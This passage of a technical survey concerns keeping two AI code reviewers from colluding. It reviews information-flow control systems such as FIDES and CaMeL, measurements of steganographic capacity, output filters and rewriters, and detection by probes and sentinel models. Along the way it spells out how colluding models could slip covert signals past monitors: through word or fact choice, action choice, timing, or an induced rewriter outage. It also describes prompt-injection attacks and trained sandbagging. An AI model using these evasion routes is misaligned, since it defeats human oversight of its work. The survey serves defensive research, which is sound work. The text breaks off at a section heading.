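Diversity can help even when it is imperfect. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a classic 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of human programmers. The agents wrote 48 acceptable programs to one specification, and the experimenters ran them all on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet grouping the programs in threes and taking a vote on their outputs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

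All of these studies measure unintentional errors by models that had no incentive to fail together. Diversity might help more against collusion than against such errors, because models from different families are less likely to share focal points. Aharon and colleagues found that models matched more when they came from the same family, but none of these studies tested colluding reviewers, whether from the same family or different ones.

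### Varying the inputs and the random numbers

Giving two reviewers different prompts is an easier way to make them differ, but it seems to achieve little. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and then combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of five programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed, even when the new prompt asked for unconventional solutions.

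*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reached a similar result with nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the average correlation of their errors. With *r* = 0.39, nine judges amount to about 2.2 votes, and adding more judges could not raise that above 2.6. Two reviewers with that correlation would amount to 1.4 votes. The estimate for the nine-judge panel stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 across different prompts and two settings for how randomly the models chose their words.

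Separate random numbers help with flaws that a model catches on some runs and misses on others. If each run misses a flaw half the time, two independent runs both miss it 25% of the time. They help very little with a flaw that the model misses 91% of the time, because two independent runs both miss it 83% of the time. Separate random numbers also stop the reviewers from using a shared generator as the coin in a correlated equilibrium, but the reviewers can use the software change as the coin instead.

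Shuffling what each reviewer sees is more useful against deliberate matching. The coordinator could list the files in a different random order for each reviewer and replace the change's reference number. A rule such as "choose the first file" would then pick different files for A and B. Researchers study a similar problem, how agents can coordinate when they can't rely on shared labels, under the name *other-play*. But both reviewers have to read the same code, so a rule based on what the code does would still work.

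The coordinator could also pick each second reviewer at random from several companies' models, without telling the first reviewer which one it picked. A colluding reviewer would then have to guess how an unknown partner would vote. This should work best if the models are about equally good, since a weak one would miss more problems even without colluding.

Some errors remain even in a very diverse pool. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems, and every model got the same 17 (5.2%) wrong, so no vote among them could have produced a right answer to those problems. Flaws that every available model misses have to be caught another way, such as by running the software against tests. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) likewise argues that review by language models is unreliable without a fixed standard of correctness to check against. The tests have to come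 from somewhere else, because tests written by the same model may miss the same flaws.

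## Agent systems that track information flow, and how they test

Using different models for A and B reduces the mistakes they share, but it doesn't control what they tell each other. To control that, several research groups have built labels like Denning's into agent systems. Microsoft researchers introduced one of the best-developed examples, FIDES, in 2025. They designed it to stop *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them. They didn't design it to stop instances from colluding, so an operator using it for that has to work out which of its guarantees still apply.

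### How FIDES labels an agent's data

An agent works in a loop. A program sends the conversation so far to a language model, the model outputs a tool call, and the program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The *planner* is the part of the agent that chooses the next step.

FIDES gives every message, tool result and tool argument two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. The user's request normally starts as trusted and public. An email from a stranger is untrusted, and only its sender and recipients may read it.

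When the agent combines data, FIDES joins the labels, so anything derived from an untrusted source is untrusted, and only people who could read every source may read the result. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a user, Alex, asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also emailed Alex. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex.

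Information flow is hardest to track through model calls. The code of an ordinary program shows which inputs can affect which outputs, but a language model may use anything in its context to choose any word. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes precise tracking through a model as an open challenge and concludes that, for now, the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs. FIDES follows this rule, so if the planner reads one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards is labeled untrusted.

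Before each tool call, an ordinary program compares the labels with the operator's policy. FIDES has two basic rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the model chose it in a trusted context.
- The agent may send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader.

If a call breaks the policy, the program blocks it or asks a person to approve it.

Suppose the operator gives reviewer A a file that B may not read. After A opens it, everything A writes has a reader list that excludes B. Under the rule on recipients, A can't send B any of that text, including text that looks harmless but hides a message.

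### Hiding data from the planner

With only these rules, an agent soon becomes useless, because after reading a single untrusted email it can take no further consequential actions. FIDES therefore tries to keep such data out of the planner's context. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data in a *variable* and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still pass that name to another tool. To forward three emails to a colleague, for example, the planner needs the names of the variables that hold them but not the text of the emails.

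If a task requires reading the data, the planner can send a question to a *quarantined model*, a language model with no access to tools. FIDES puts the answer in a new variable. The planner can read that variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to a calendar. The planner calls the quarantined model to check for a request and reads the yes-or-no answer, which is the only information it receives from the emails. If the answer is yes, the planner calls the quarantined model again to extract the details into another variable, which it passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

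FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer in a fixed format and record that format, or *type*, in the label. It orders types by how much information they can carry:

Boolean ≤ enumeration ≤ string

A Boolean is a yes or a no, an enumeration is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is free text. The operator can use this order as a release rule. For example, the policy might let an untrusted Boolean, but not an untrusted string, influence a payment, because an attacker can't fit instructions into a yes or a no. Releasing data this way is a form of endorsement for untrusted data and of declassification for confidential data.

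The order ranks types but does not track how often the agent uses them. In any lattice, joining a label with itself gives the same label, so the combined label of ten Boolean answers is still Boolean, although the answers can carry ten bits. To limit the total, the operator has to keep a separate count. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes another system, GAAP, which could help because it keeps a history of disclosures across tasks.

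A single Boolean may also be enough to carry a covert signal if the quarantined model is colluding with the planner. The FIDES tests used the same model in both roles, which is reasonable when the threat is an outsider's email but gives little protection when the threat is collusion by the model itself.

### Results on AgentDojo

FIDES's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and, in the version they used, 36 attack goals. Its four simulated environments are an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. The designers used two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1, and compared FIDES with a basic planner that shows the model every tool result.

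With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude some attacks that AgentDojo scored as successes, including three against FIDES with the checks on, which the designers discounted after inspecting them. One reason for excluding attacks is that AgentDojo sometimes counts a tool call as a success even when the policy has blocked it.

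The policy checks therefore provide the security, and the variables make the agent more useful under those checks. The table gives the share of tasks each planner completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four environments.

| Planner | GPT-4o, checks off | GPT-4o, checks on | o1, checks off | o1, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84% | 42% | 84% | 44% |
| FIDES | 61% | 50% | 78% | 61% |

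With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. With the checks off, it completed 6.3 points fewer than the basic planner with o1. The full loss in task completion from adding protection, measured from the basic planner without checks to FIDES with them, was 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 points with o1.

AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so the designers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result of zero successful attacks therefore assumes correct labels and doesn't measure how often an operator would trust the wrong source. The designers also left out typed answers because most tasks didn't need them, so the release rule wasn't tested on AgentDojo.

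Newer models and better planning help these systems complete more tasks under their restrictions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, tested FIDES with two OpenAI models from 2025 and counted how often each agent needed a person's approval. With o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without any approvals, while FIDES completed 50.1% and the researchers' own system, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. Prudentia builds on FIDES but gives the planner the labels and rules, so it can look for a permitted way to do the task.

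Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole piece of data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES on the tasks it completed (19.2 versus 36.8). It completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%).

Both features require more caution if the planner might collude. A planner that knows the rules can look for permitted ways to send a signal as well as to do its job. If a person endorses A's whole report, B can act on all of it.

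Microsoft (2026) now includes FIDES as an experimental feature in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. It has also added experimental support to the command-line version of its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, but this doesn't yet cover every tool.

### What FIDES guarantees

FIDES's guarantee for confidentiality is a property called *explicit secrecy*. Take one particular sequence of steps that an agent might follow, and let *g* be the function that describes how those steps change the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any two starting stores *d*₁ and *d*₂:

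if *d*₁ and *d*₂ have the same public data, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) have the same public data

This rules out explicit flows, but the definition holds the sequence of steps fixed. Noninterference would also require that secret data not affect which publicly observable steps the agent takes.

Suppose an agent reads a confidential file and then posts one of two public documents, which it has kept in variables. Both documents are labeled public, so either post passes the check on recipients. Each sequence of actions also satisfies explicit secrecy, because the content posted in that sequence doesn't depend on the file. But if the agent chose the document based on the file's contents, the choice creates an implicit flow, and anyone who knows how the agent chose learns one bit about the file from the post. The model also leaves out timing and the size of network messages.

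FIDES's designers judged full noninterference for confidentiality too restrictive, because once an agent had used a tool that might read secret data, it could no longer use any tool that might change public data. They point out that other practical systems, such as the Android tracking tool TaintDroid, also settle for less than full noninterference.

The integrity guarantee is stronger because the policy also checks the label on the *decision* to call a tool, which is the label of the planner's whole context. If the context is trusted, nothing in it depends on untrusted data, so changing that data could not have changed the decision. This amounts to noninterference for the choice of consequential actions, apart from deliberate exceptions such as typed answers and endorsements. Applying the same check to confidentiality would impose the restriction that the designers rejected.

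Even for integrity, the guarantee covers only what the policy checks. In the AgentDojo tests, the policy for most consequential actions checked the decision to act but not the action's arguments. An attacker could therefore still change, for example, the wording of a summary that the agent sent.

The proof of explicit secrecy also assumes that the language model is deterministic, but real models usually sample their output. Covering implicit flows as well would require something closer to probabilistic noninterference.

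### When the model is the sender

Kolluri and colleagues state that FIDES and Prudentia assume the user, the tools and the planner's model are all trusted, and that only outside data may be hostile. In collusion, reviewer A's planner is the sender, so the attacker is a component that both systems trust.

The limits on explicit flows still hold after this change. An ordinary program maintains the labels, and A can't remove one by rewording or encrypting what it has read, because everything A writes gets the labels of everything in its context. Hidden variables also still work, because A can't repeat the contents of a variable it has never read.

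These protections depend on labelling conservatively. Kolluri and colleagues describe how the RTBAS system estimates which inputs mattered to an output, either from the model's internal attention or by asking a model to judge. The output can then carry fewer labels, which lets the agent do more. If reviewers were colluding, however, the operator would be relying on the internal attention of a suspected model or on another model's judgment of it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that measure how much an output reveals about each input. These would work better against leaks of large files than against a strategic sender, which may need to send only one bit.

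The integrity guarantee still holds but is no longer useful. A trusted context means only that no outsider has influenced what the planner read. The planner itself may still have bad intentions, and A could decide to let a bad change through without reading any untrusted data.

Robust declassification becomes a weakness for the same reason. Many of the policies in the AgentDojo tests let an agent send data to someone outside the reader list if it decided to in a trusted context, assuming the user wanted this. Microsoft gives a similar example policy for posting to a chat channel. These policies are sensible if the attacker is outside the agent, but they let a colluding planner release any data it chooses. An operator worried about collusion should require both a trusted context and permitted readers. FIDES can enforce both conditions, and its designers did so for one tool, which adds people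 to a calendar event.

A more basic gap is that labels record where data came from, but a model's own intentions have no labelled source. If A has read only its instructions and the software change, both labelled as trusted and readable by B, then anything A writes gets the same labels, including a signal to approve the change.

The operator can close this gap by treating A itself as a source, so that everything it writes carries the label {A}. FIDES allows this because its rules work with any lattice of labels. But A's report can then reach B only through a deliberate release, such as a template.

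Even with these labels, A can signal to B by choosing among permitted actions whose effects B can see. If A may edit either of two files that B can read, the choice of file can carry one bit. Preventing this requires separating what each reviewer can change from what the other can observe, as in the noninterference theorems.

### Fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, another system from 2025, gives the planner less freedom. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the planner sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and it writes a complete Python program before seeing any of the data. CaMeL then runs the program, sends any text that needs reading to a quarantined model, tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before each tool call.

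Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch that the planner didn't write. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *control-flow integrity*. A planner in FIDES can read a variable and change its plan, but this results in a more restrictive label. CaMeL is more rigid because its planner can't change its plan this way.

That rigidity could help against a strategic sender. If A must write its program before it reads the software change, its planner can't study the change and then pick the most useful fact to send. The operator can also inspect the program before it runs. But the program may contain branches that depend on the data, and a quarantined model's answers determine which branch runs. If that model is another copy of A, it can read the change and choose an answer that sends B a signal.

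### Carrying labels from one agent to another

Protecting each agent separately does not secure the text passed between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues study hierarchies in which a parent agent calls other agents as tools, and each called agent treats its parent as its user. Text that the parent handled as untrusted data can therefore reach a called agent as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*.

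They also prove a general version of the problem. Suppose the agents can call any tool they have and can put its results in a request to another agent. Then a hierarchy of two or more agents with even one untrusted data source lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has that property on its own. McCullough found a similar failure when he connected secure components, although in his case randomness cancelled out, while here the system loses a label.

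The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request to another agent into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter that runs the parent's program rejects an instruction if any part of it depends on a tool's output. Such data must go into a variable, which keeps the record of where the data came from. The receiving planner never sees the variable's contents.

To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the tools in each AgentDojo environment among two to four agents and added an orchestrator to direct them. They made 949 attack attempts on each of five models in each setup. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. Results varied widely between models. With GPT-4.1, the success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% and then to zero, while no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even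 without CaMeL. The researchers warn that stronger attacks that adapt to the model might succeed against GPT-5.5.

They measured how the defenses affect task completion on another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator divides professional tasks among four agents. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the strongest models they tested, running CaMeL on each agent cut task completion by an average of 13.4 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL cut it by 0.85 points more than that.

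These experiments tested whether outsiders could redirect the agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues turned off CaMeL's rules on where data may go, so the results provide no evidence about whether agents could leak data to one another.

In the running example, multi-CaMeL would deliver A's report to B as a variable. B's planner couldn't read the report, so A couldn't give the planner new instructions. But B's quarantined model could read it, and if that model wrote B's verdict, A could still affect the verdict. Multi-CaMeL also trusts anything a parent agent writes that isn't based on tool outputs. That causes no problem when the parent is an ordinary program like the coordinator, but a colluding parent could put its own message in the instruction it writes.

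*SafeFlow* (2026) describes a system in which risk labels follow messages between agents, and the data agents retrieve, until an explicit release rule is satisfied. Its default labels mark risks such as access to passwords and data sent outside the system. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, SafeFlow uses a model to identify risks and assemble evidence, which fixed rules then check. This could catch some risks that labels based on the data's source would miss, but a message that looks harmless to the model may never get a risk label.

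*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets an agent hand untrusted data to a subagent that can still use tools, because flow rules restrict the subagent's calls once it has read the data. The subagent's answer carries a label, which the main agent takes on if it reads the answer. The subagent has more freedom than a quarantined model, but a colluding subagent could also signal through its choice of permitted calls.

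Conservative labels can also work for an agent whose internals the operator can't inspect, such as one that another company runs. The operator can give each output the combined labels of everything the agent has received. This requires all of the agent's inputs to pass through the operator's system. If the agent has its own memory or web access, it may be using unlabeled data, so the operator should assume the most restrictive label for everything the agent sends. Multi-CaMeL needs more access than this because its interpreter has to run each agent's program.

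Labels that can only become more restrictive spread quickly through a group of agents, a problem called *label creep*. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured it in a simulation with no language models. Each agent kept every label it encountered, including labels on data it only passed along. The researchers generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each and counted how many calls involved sensitive data or happened after an agent had picked up a sensitive label.

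Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly. With five working agents and four sensitive calls per task, sending everything through a central agent raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points compared with linking every pair. Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them also reduced the spread, but no arrangement stopped it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agent systems also need ways to declassify data.

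Their results conflict with the aim of keeping reviewers apart, because every direct link is another permitted channel. Linking every pair takes 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20. The coordinator in the running example is an ordinary program, so it can avoid much of the label creep without extra links by storing the two reports separately, each with its own label. A language model in the same position would mix the reports, so once it had read both, everything it wrote would carry both labels, and it couldn't send either reviewer even a routine question without a deliberate release.

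## Measurements on channels that carry natural language

Labels can ensure that A's report reaches B only when the coordinator deliberately releases it, but they don't limit what its wording can convey. Like the letters between Simmons's prisoners, free text can carry information in every choice between acceptable wordings.

If reviewer A writes a summary with 50 places where either of two wordings would do, the summary has 2⁵⁰ acceptable versions, about 1.1 quadrillion, and can carry up to 50 bits. A fixed form with one yes/no field has two versions and can carry 1 bit, which is why FIDES ranks a yes or no below free text.

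Imitating an honest writer's habits lowers this figure, as it does for verdicts. If honest copies of the model pick the first wording 60% of the time, the entropy is 0.971 bits per choice, or 48.5 bits per summary. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves, for a broad class of text sources, that a hidden message can use almost all of this entropy in long texts without changing their statistics. A would therefore lose only 1.5 of the 50 bits.

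Even when the wording is standardized, A can encode information in its choice of facts. If A knows 20 facts about a software change and has room for five, it can choose among 15,504 selections, so its choice can carry 13.9 bits.

### The limit on any detector

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin defined how well a message is hidden by comparing two probability distributions. One, *C*, describes innocent text, and the other, *S*, describes text with hidden messages. As *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates the definition, a hiding method is ε-secure against someone who only reads the text if

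*D*(*C* ‖ *S*) = Σₓ *C*(*x*) ln (*C*(*x*) / *S*(*x*)) < ε

*D*, the relative entropy, is zero when the two distributions are identical, and the hiding is then perfect.

This definition limits every possible detector. A detector flags some set of texts, and its success depends on how much more often hidden messages fall into that set than innocent texts do. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, uses a standard inequality to show that this difference is at most √(ε/2), so

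share of hidden messages caught ≤ share of innocent texts flagged + √(ε/2)

If A uses its 50 choices evenly to send the full 50 bits, while honest copies prefer the first wording 60% of the time, *D* is about 1.01. A detector that flags 1% of honest copies' summaries could then catch at most 72% of A's. If A also uses the first wording 60% of the time, *D* is zero, and the same detector catches 1% of A's summaries, no better than flagging at random.

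Small departures from the normal pattern of honest messages can add up. If *D* is 0.005 per message, a detector can beat chance by at most 5 percentage points on one message. For 100 independent messages, *D* is 0.5, which raises the limit to 50 points. Keeping long records therefore helps the operator detect hidden communication, unless the hiding is perfect.

Real detectors are also limited because nobody knows the distribution of innocent text from a language model. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that estimating this distribution is circular, because it requires already knowing which samples are innocent. Schroeder de Witt notes that theory and experiments show capable models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text so that a monitor cannot practically detect them by reading.

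### Filtering every outgoing message

Cachin's limit applies to a monitor that only reads the text, but an operator can also change the text before it arrives. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter from the software company Enclawed that does this in ten stages to all of an agent's outgoing text.

The first stage normalizes the text by removing invisible characters, replacing look-alike letters with ordinary ones, and standardizing spacing and the fields of structured data. Later stages block passwords and other credentials, replace synonyms and contractions with one standard choice, and control when messages leave. An optional stage has a language model rewrite the whole message.

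The filter also limits rates by giving each destination an allowance of hidden bits that refills steadily. A scanner estimates how much data each message might conceal and deducts that from the allowance. A block of encoded data, for example, counts for up to 6 bits per character. If the allowance refilled at 60 bits an hour, a 100-character block could use up ten hours' worth. Once the allowance runs out, the filter delays or cancels further suspicious messages. Metere describes the estimates as deliberate overcounts, which seems right for encoded blocks. But a summary with 50 free wording choices looks like any other prose, so a scanner that searches for encoded or incompressible text could easily underestimate the data hidden in it.

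To estimate the remaining capacity, Metere built programs that hide random bits in messages and matching programs that try to recover them after filtering. The estimate is the mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) between each hidden bit *X* and the recovered bit *Y*. Chance matches make this slightly too high in a finite sample, so Metere subtracts a standard correction. For binary variables and *N* samples, the correction is 1/(2*N* ln 2) bits, or about 0.0007 bits for 1,000 samples.

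When the filter enforced every stage, the estimated capacity was zero for every text encoder tested, over 20 trials each. With the default settings, capacity fell by only 60.2% on average, because the filter at first enforces only changes that are very unlikely to harm legitimate messages. The encoder that used word choice kept its full capacity under those settings, although the filter logged every attempt.

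Rounding the sending times in the filter left about a fifth of the timing channel's capacity. Releasing messages at a constant rate removed the rest, but it also delays legitimate messages.

Metere concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. The coordinator can hide a missing verdict, but inventing a convincing free-text report would be much harder.

### Why a measured zero is not a proof

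Testing one encoder with one decoder gives only a lower bound on a channel's capacity, so a result of zero shows that this pair failed, but another pair might succeed.

In Metere's own tests on images, one setting reduced one encoder to chance accuracy, but a slightly different encoder still delivered every bit. Metere chose a stronger default that stopped both, and acknowledges that a further variation would get past the new default.

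The same can happen with text. Suppose a filter standardizes 40 of the 50 wording choices in A's summary. A test whose encoder uses only those 40 will measure zero leakage, even though another encoder could send 10 bits through the remaining ten. Metere assumes an attacker who knows the defence and picks an encoding to evade it, but the benchmark's encoders were fixed in advance. They are still useful as a regression test, because a filter that fails against them is certainly leaking.

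A guarantee against unknown encoders has to come from counting the different messages the filter can produce, as with the coordinator's template. For free text, even after normalization, that number is too large to give a useful limit.

### Rewriting by a separate model

A separate language model can remove many more wording choices than a list of synonyms because it rewrites the text from scratch. Metere argues that this makes the model the stronger defence but left it out of the benchmark, partly because its output varies from run to run.

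In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt found in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* that rewriting text almost always cut its hidden content to less than about 3 bits per kilobyte. More can survive with a different encoder, for which *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026) measured about 39 bits per kilobyte before rewriting and 14 after. At those rates, a rewritten 5-kilobyte report could carry up to about 15 bits by the earlier measurement and about 70 by the later one. A needs only 10 bits to point B to one of 1,024 software changes.

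The operator should rewrite every message, not just suspicious ones. *StegoGuard-LM* (2026) compared the two policies on 104 messages hidden through the choice of synonyms. Rewriting everything prevented full recovery of 103 of them. When the system rewrote only what a detector flagged, with the detector set to limit false alarms, it prevented full recovery of one. Preventing full recovery is a lenient test, because B may need only part of a message.

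Rewriting makes text less useful, though the loss depends on the task. Roger and Greenblatt found very little loss on mathematics problems but an 8% drop in performance on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions.

Anwar and colleagues tested where rewriting fails. They trained a model to write summaries of loan applications that secretly indicated the applicant's nationality, and to decide from a summary whether to accept the application. They built the data so that nationality fully determined the correct decision, while the financial details alone gave the right answer only about 70% of the time. The signal was in the formatting, the wording or the meaning of the summary, with two versions of each. They instructed a mild rewriter to keep the structure and every detail, and a stronger one to disrupt any possible hidden signal while keeping the meaning. The table gives the share of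 correct decisions over 1,000 summaries per version.

| Where the signal lay | No rewriting | Mild rewriter | Stronger rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

The 38% result is less reassuring than it looks, because a receiver that knows it is wrong 62% of the time on a yes/no question can reverse its answers and be right 62% of the time.

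Both rewriters left signals carried by meaning almost intact. Any rewriter that preserves meaning has this limit. If A signals by reporting one true flaw and omitting another, preserving the report's meaning also preserves the signal. Removing the signal would require changing which facts B learns, and B needs those facts to do its job.

The stronger rewriter also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries that Anwar and colleagues sampled, compared with 3% for the mild one. In one case it changed annual expenses to monthly without changing the number. The stronger rewriter also made decisions more lenient. On summaries with no hidden signal, accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on applications that should have been rejected and rose from 71% to 74% on those that should have been accepted. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to vaguer language that hid warning signs such as high expenses. A rewriter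 that did the same to code reviews would make B more likely to approve bad changes.

Like a checker, a rewriter that runs on the reviewers' own weights could cooperate with them. Metere warns that text sent for rewriting may contain instructions that take over the rewriter. In Metere's design, a message goes out unrewritten if the rewriting model is unavailable, so that an outage doesn't stop the agent from working. When two agents are suspected of colluding, the coordinator should hold the message back instead, because otherwise A could get unrewritten messages through by causing an outage.

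### Detecting collusion from behaviour alone

An operator may also want to detect collusion, and the available methods depend on what the operator can see. When the agents belong to several companies, nobody can inspect all of the models, so a monitor can use only messages, tool calls and timing.

Ghanem proposed a detector for this case. It measures how strongly agents' outputs predict the outcome across many runs, and checks whether that link disappears when the agents' identities are shuffled. It also looks for unusual wording, timing and tool calls. The detector combines these signals into one score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which is set on runs without collusion to keep the false alarm rate at 1% or 0.1%. The detector is so far only a proposal, and Ghanem labels all the performance figures "illustrative placeholders", so they provide no evidence that it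 works.

A test like this could give a false positive for two copies of one model, because A's verdicts predict B's whenever both miss the same flaws, even if they never communicate. The operator can reduce this problem by having both copies review the same software change many times, since isolated copies' verdicts on one fixed change should be independent. If each copy approves the change half the time, both should approve it in about 250 of 1,000 runs. A count of 400 would be strong evidence of a channel, or of some varying input that both can see, such as the time of day. The test is of little use in the second round, where A's report is supposed to influence B.

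Ghanem's version of Cachin's limit also covers monitors with incomplete records. If the monitor sees only a fraction ρ of the colluders' messages, and the messages are independent, it can beat chance by at most √(ρε/2). With a quarter of the messages, this limit is half what it would be with all of them.

### Looking inside the models

An operator who runs the models can also examine their *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers called *probes* to separate the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones. They combined the probes' scores across the agents in each group.

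The probes were trained on committee discussions and tested on a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and secretly signals to a teammate through table talk. The best method for each of four open-weight models had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random colluding case above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Language models that read only the table talk did much worse. Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding runs when given a few examples of collusion. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every run, including the honest ones, when told to look for suspicious behaviour.

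In these tests, the researchers had instructed the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues also tried the probes on collusion that arose without instructions, where the probes worked only partially. Reading transcripts would hardly have helped either, since in one of these environments the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes.

The near-perfect scores may mostly reflect the instruction to collude. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) added agents that received the same instruction but refused. The published probe method did not distinguish them from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A new probe trained on both groups scored 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and the agents' private messages from the text the model processed. The score may have fallen partly because the shortened text was unlike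 anything in the probe's training data.

Mohsin and Rahman found that earlier tests also inflated scores by evaluating each committee after its vote, when the result was already visible. A rule based only on the votes scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it, when an operator could still have intervened.

They did find signs of the decision itself. When agents with identical instructions chose freely whether to collude, a probe trained on their choices scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. Used as a monitor before the vote, the probe caught 45% of attempts with a 1% false-alarm rate. If two reviewers handled 1,000 changes a day and colluded on one of them, the monitor would raise about ten false alarms a day and catch the collusion a little less than half the time. About 4% of its alarms would be real.

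Probes did much better, at 0.995, when the researchers trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights instead of instructing them to collude. This is closer to what an operator of two reviewers would fear. But those agents sat on committees with honest agents without that training, and Mohsin and Rahman note that the probes may have detected some other trace of it. Two reviewers with the same weights would not differ in this way.

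### Testing what a message is worth to its reader

Anwar and colleagues propose a test in which the operator gives the same message to the suspected receiver and to a *sentinel*, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any secret code. If the message helps the receiver more than the sentinel, it probably contains something that the sentinel can't read. The test doesn't require activations or a sample of innocent text.

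Let *I*(receiver) be the improvement in the receiver's score on some task when it sees the message, and *I*(sentinel) the same for the sentinel. The *steganographic gap* is

Δ = *I*(receiver) − *I*(sentinel)

Suppose the task is to find the flawed part of a software change. If A's report raises B's accuracy from 60% to 90% and the sentinel's from 60% to 70%, the gap is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. Dividing this by B's 30-point improvement gives a normalized gap of 0.67, meaning the sentinel couldn't use two-thirds of the benefit B got from the report.

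Like g-leakage, the gap measures a message's value, not its length, so one decisive bit can produce a large gap. In a test with models trained to reason in code words, the normalized gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had no such training and about zero when the sentinel was the same model as the receiver. An operator therefore can't use a third copy of the reviewers as the sentinel. Even a related model may be a poor choice. In another test, the gap was smaller with sentinels based on GPT-4.1, the receiver's original model, than with sentinels based on GPT-5, perhaps because the GPT-4.1 sentinels could partly read the receiver's code.

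The test also misses signals that any capable model would understand. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to make loan summaries sound positive or negative depending on the applicant's nationality. An untrained sentinel used the tone at least as well as the trained receiver, so there was no positive gap, even though the summaries conveyed which decision to make. If A tells B to approve a change by describing it warmly, the gap may also be zero.

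The operator also has to choose the right task, because a message about which change to approve may not help anyone find a flaw. A receiver that suspects a test can hide its advantage by performing badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues suggest keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels, so the receiver doesn't know what score to imitate. They also warn that the test fails if the receiver acts on the message only after the test. B might store A's signal in its notes and use it weeks later, on a different change.

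## Verified isolation and isolation failures in running systems

Filters, probes and sentinels deal with a signal after A has sent it, while isolation is meant to keep A's actions from affecting B at all. An operating system can enforce isolation through its *kernel*, the core that controls what memory each program can use and when it runs. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a version of noninterference for a small, working general-purpose kernel of that name. The proof does not cover effects on timing.

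### The proof for seL4

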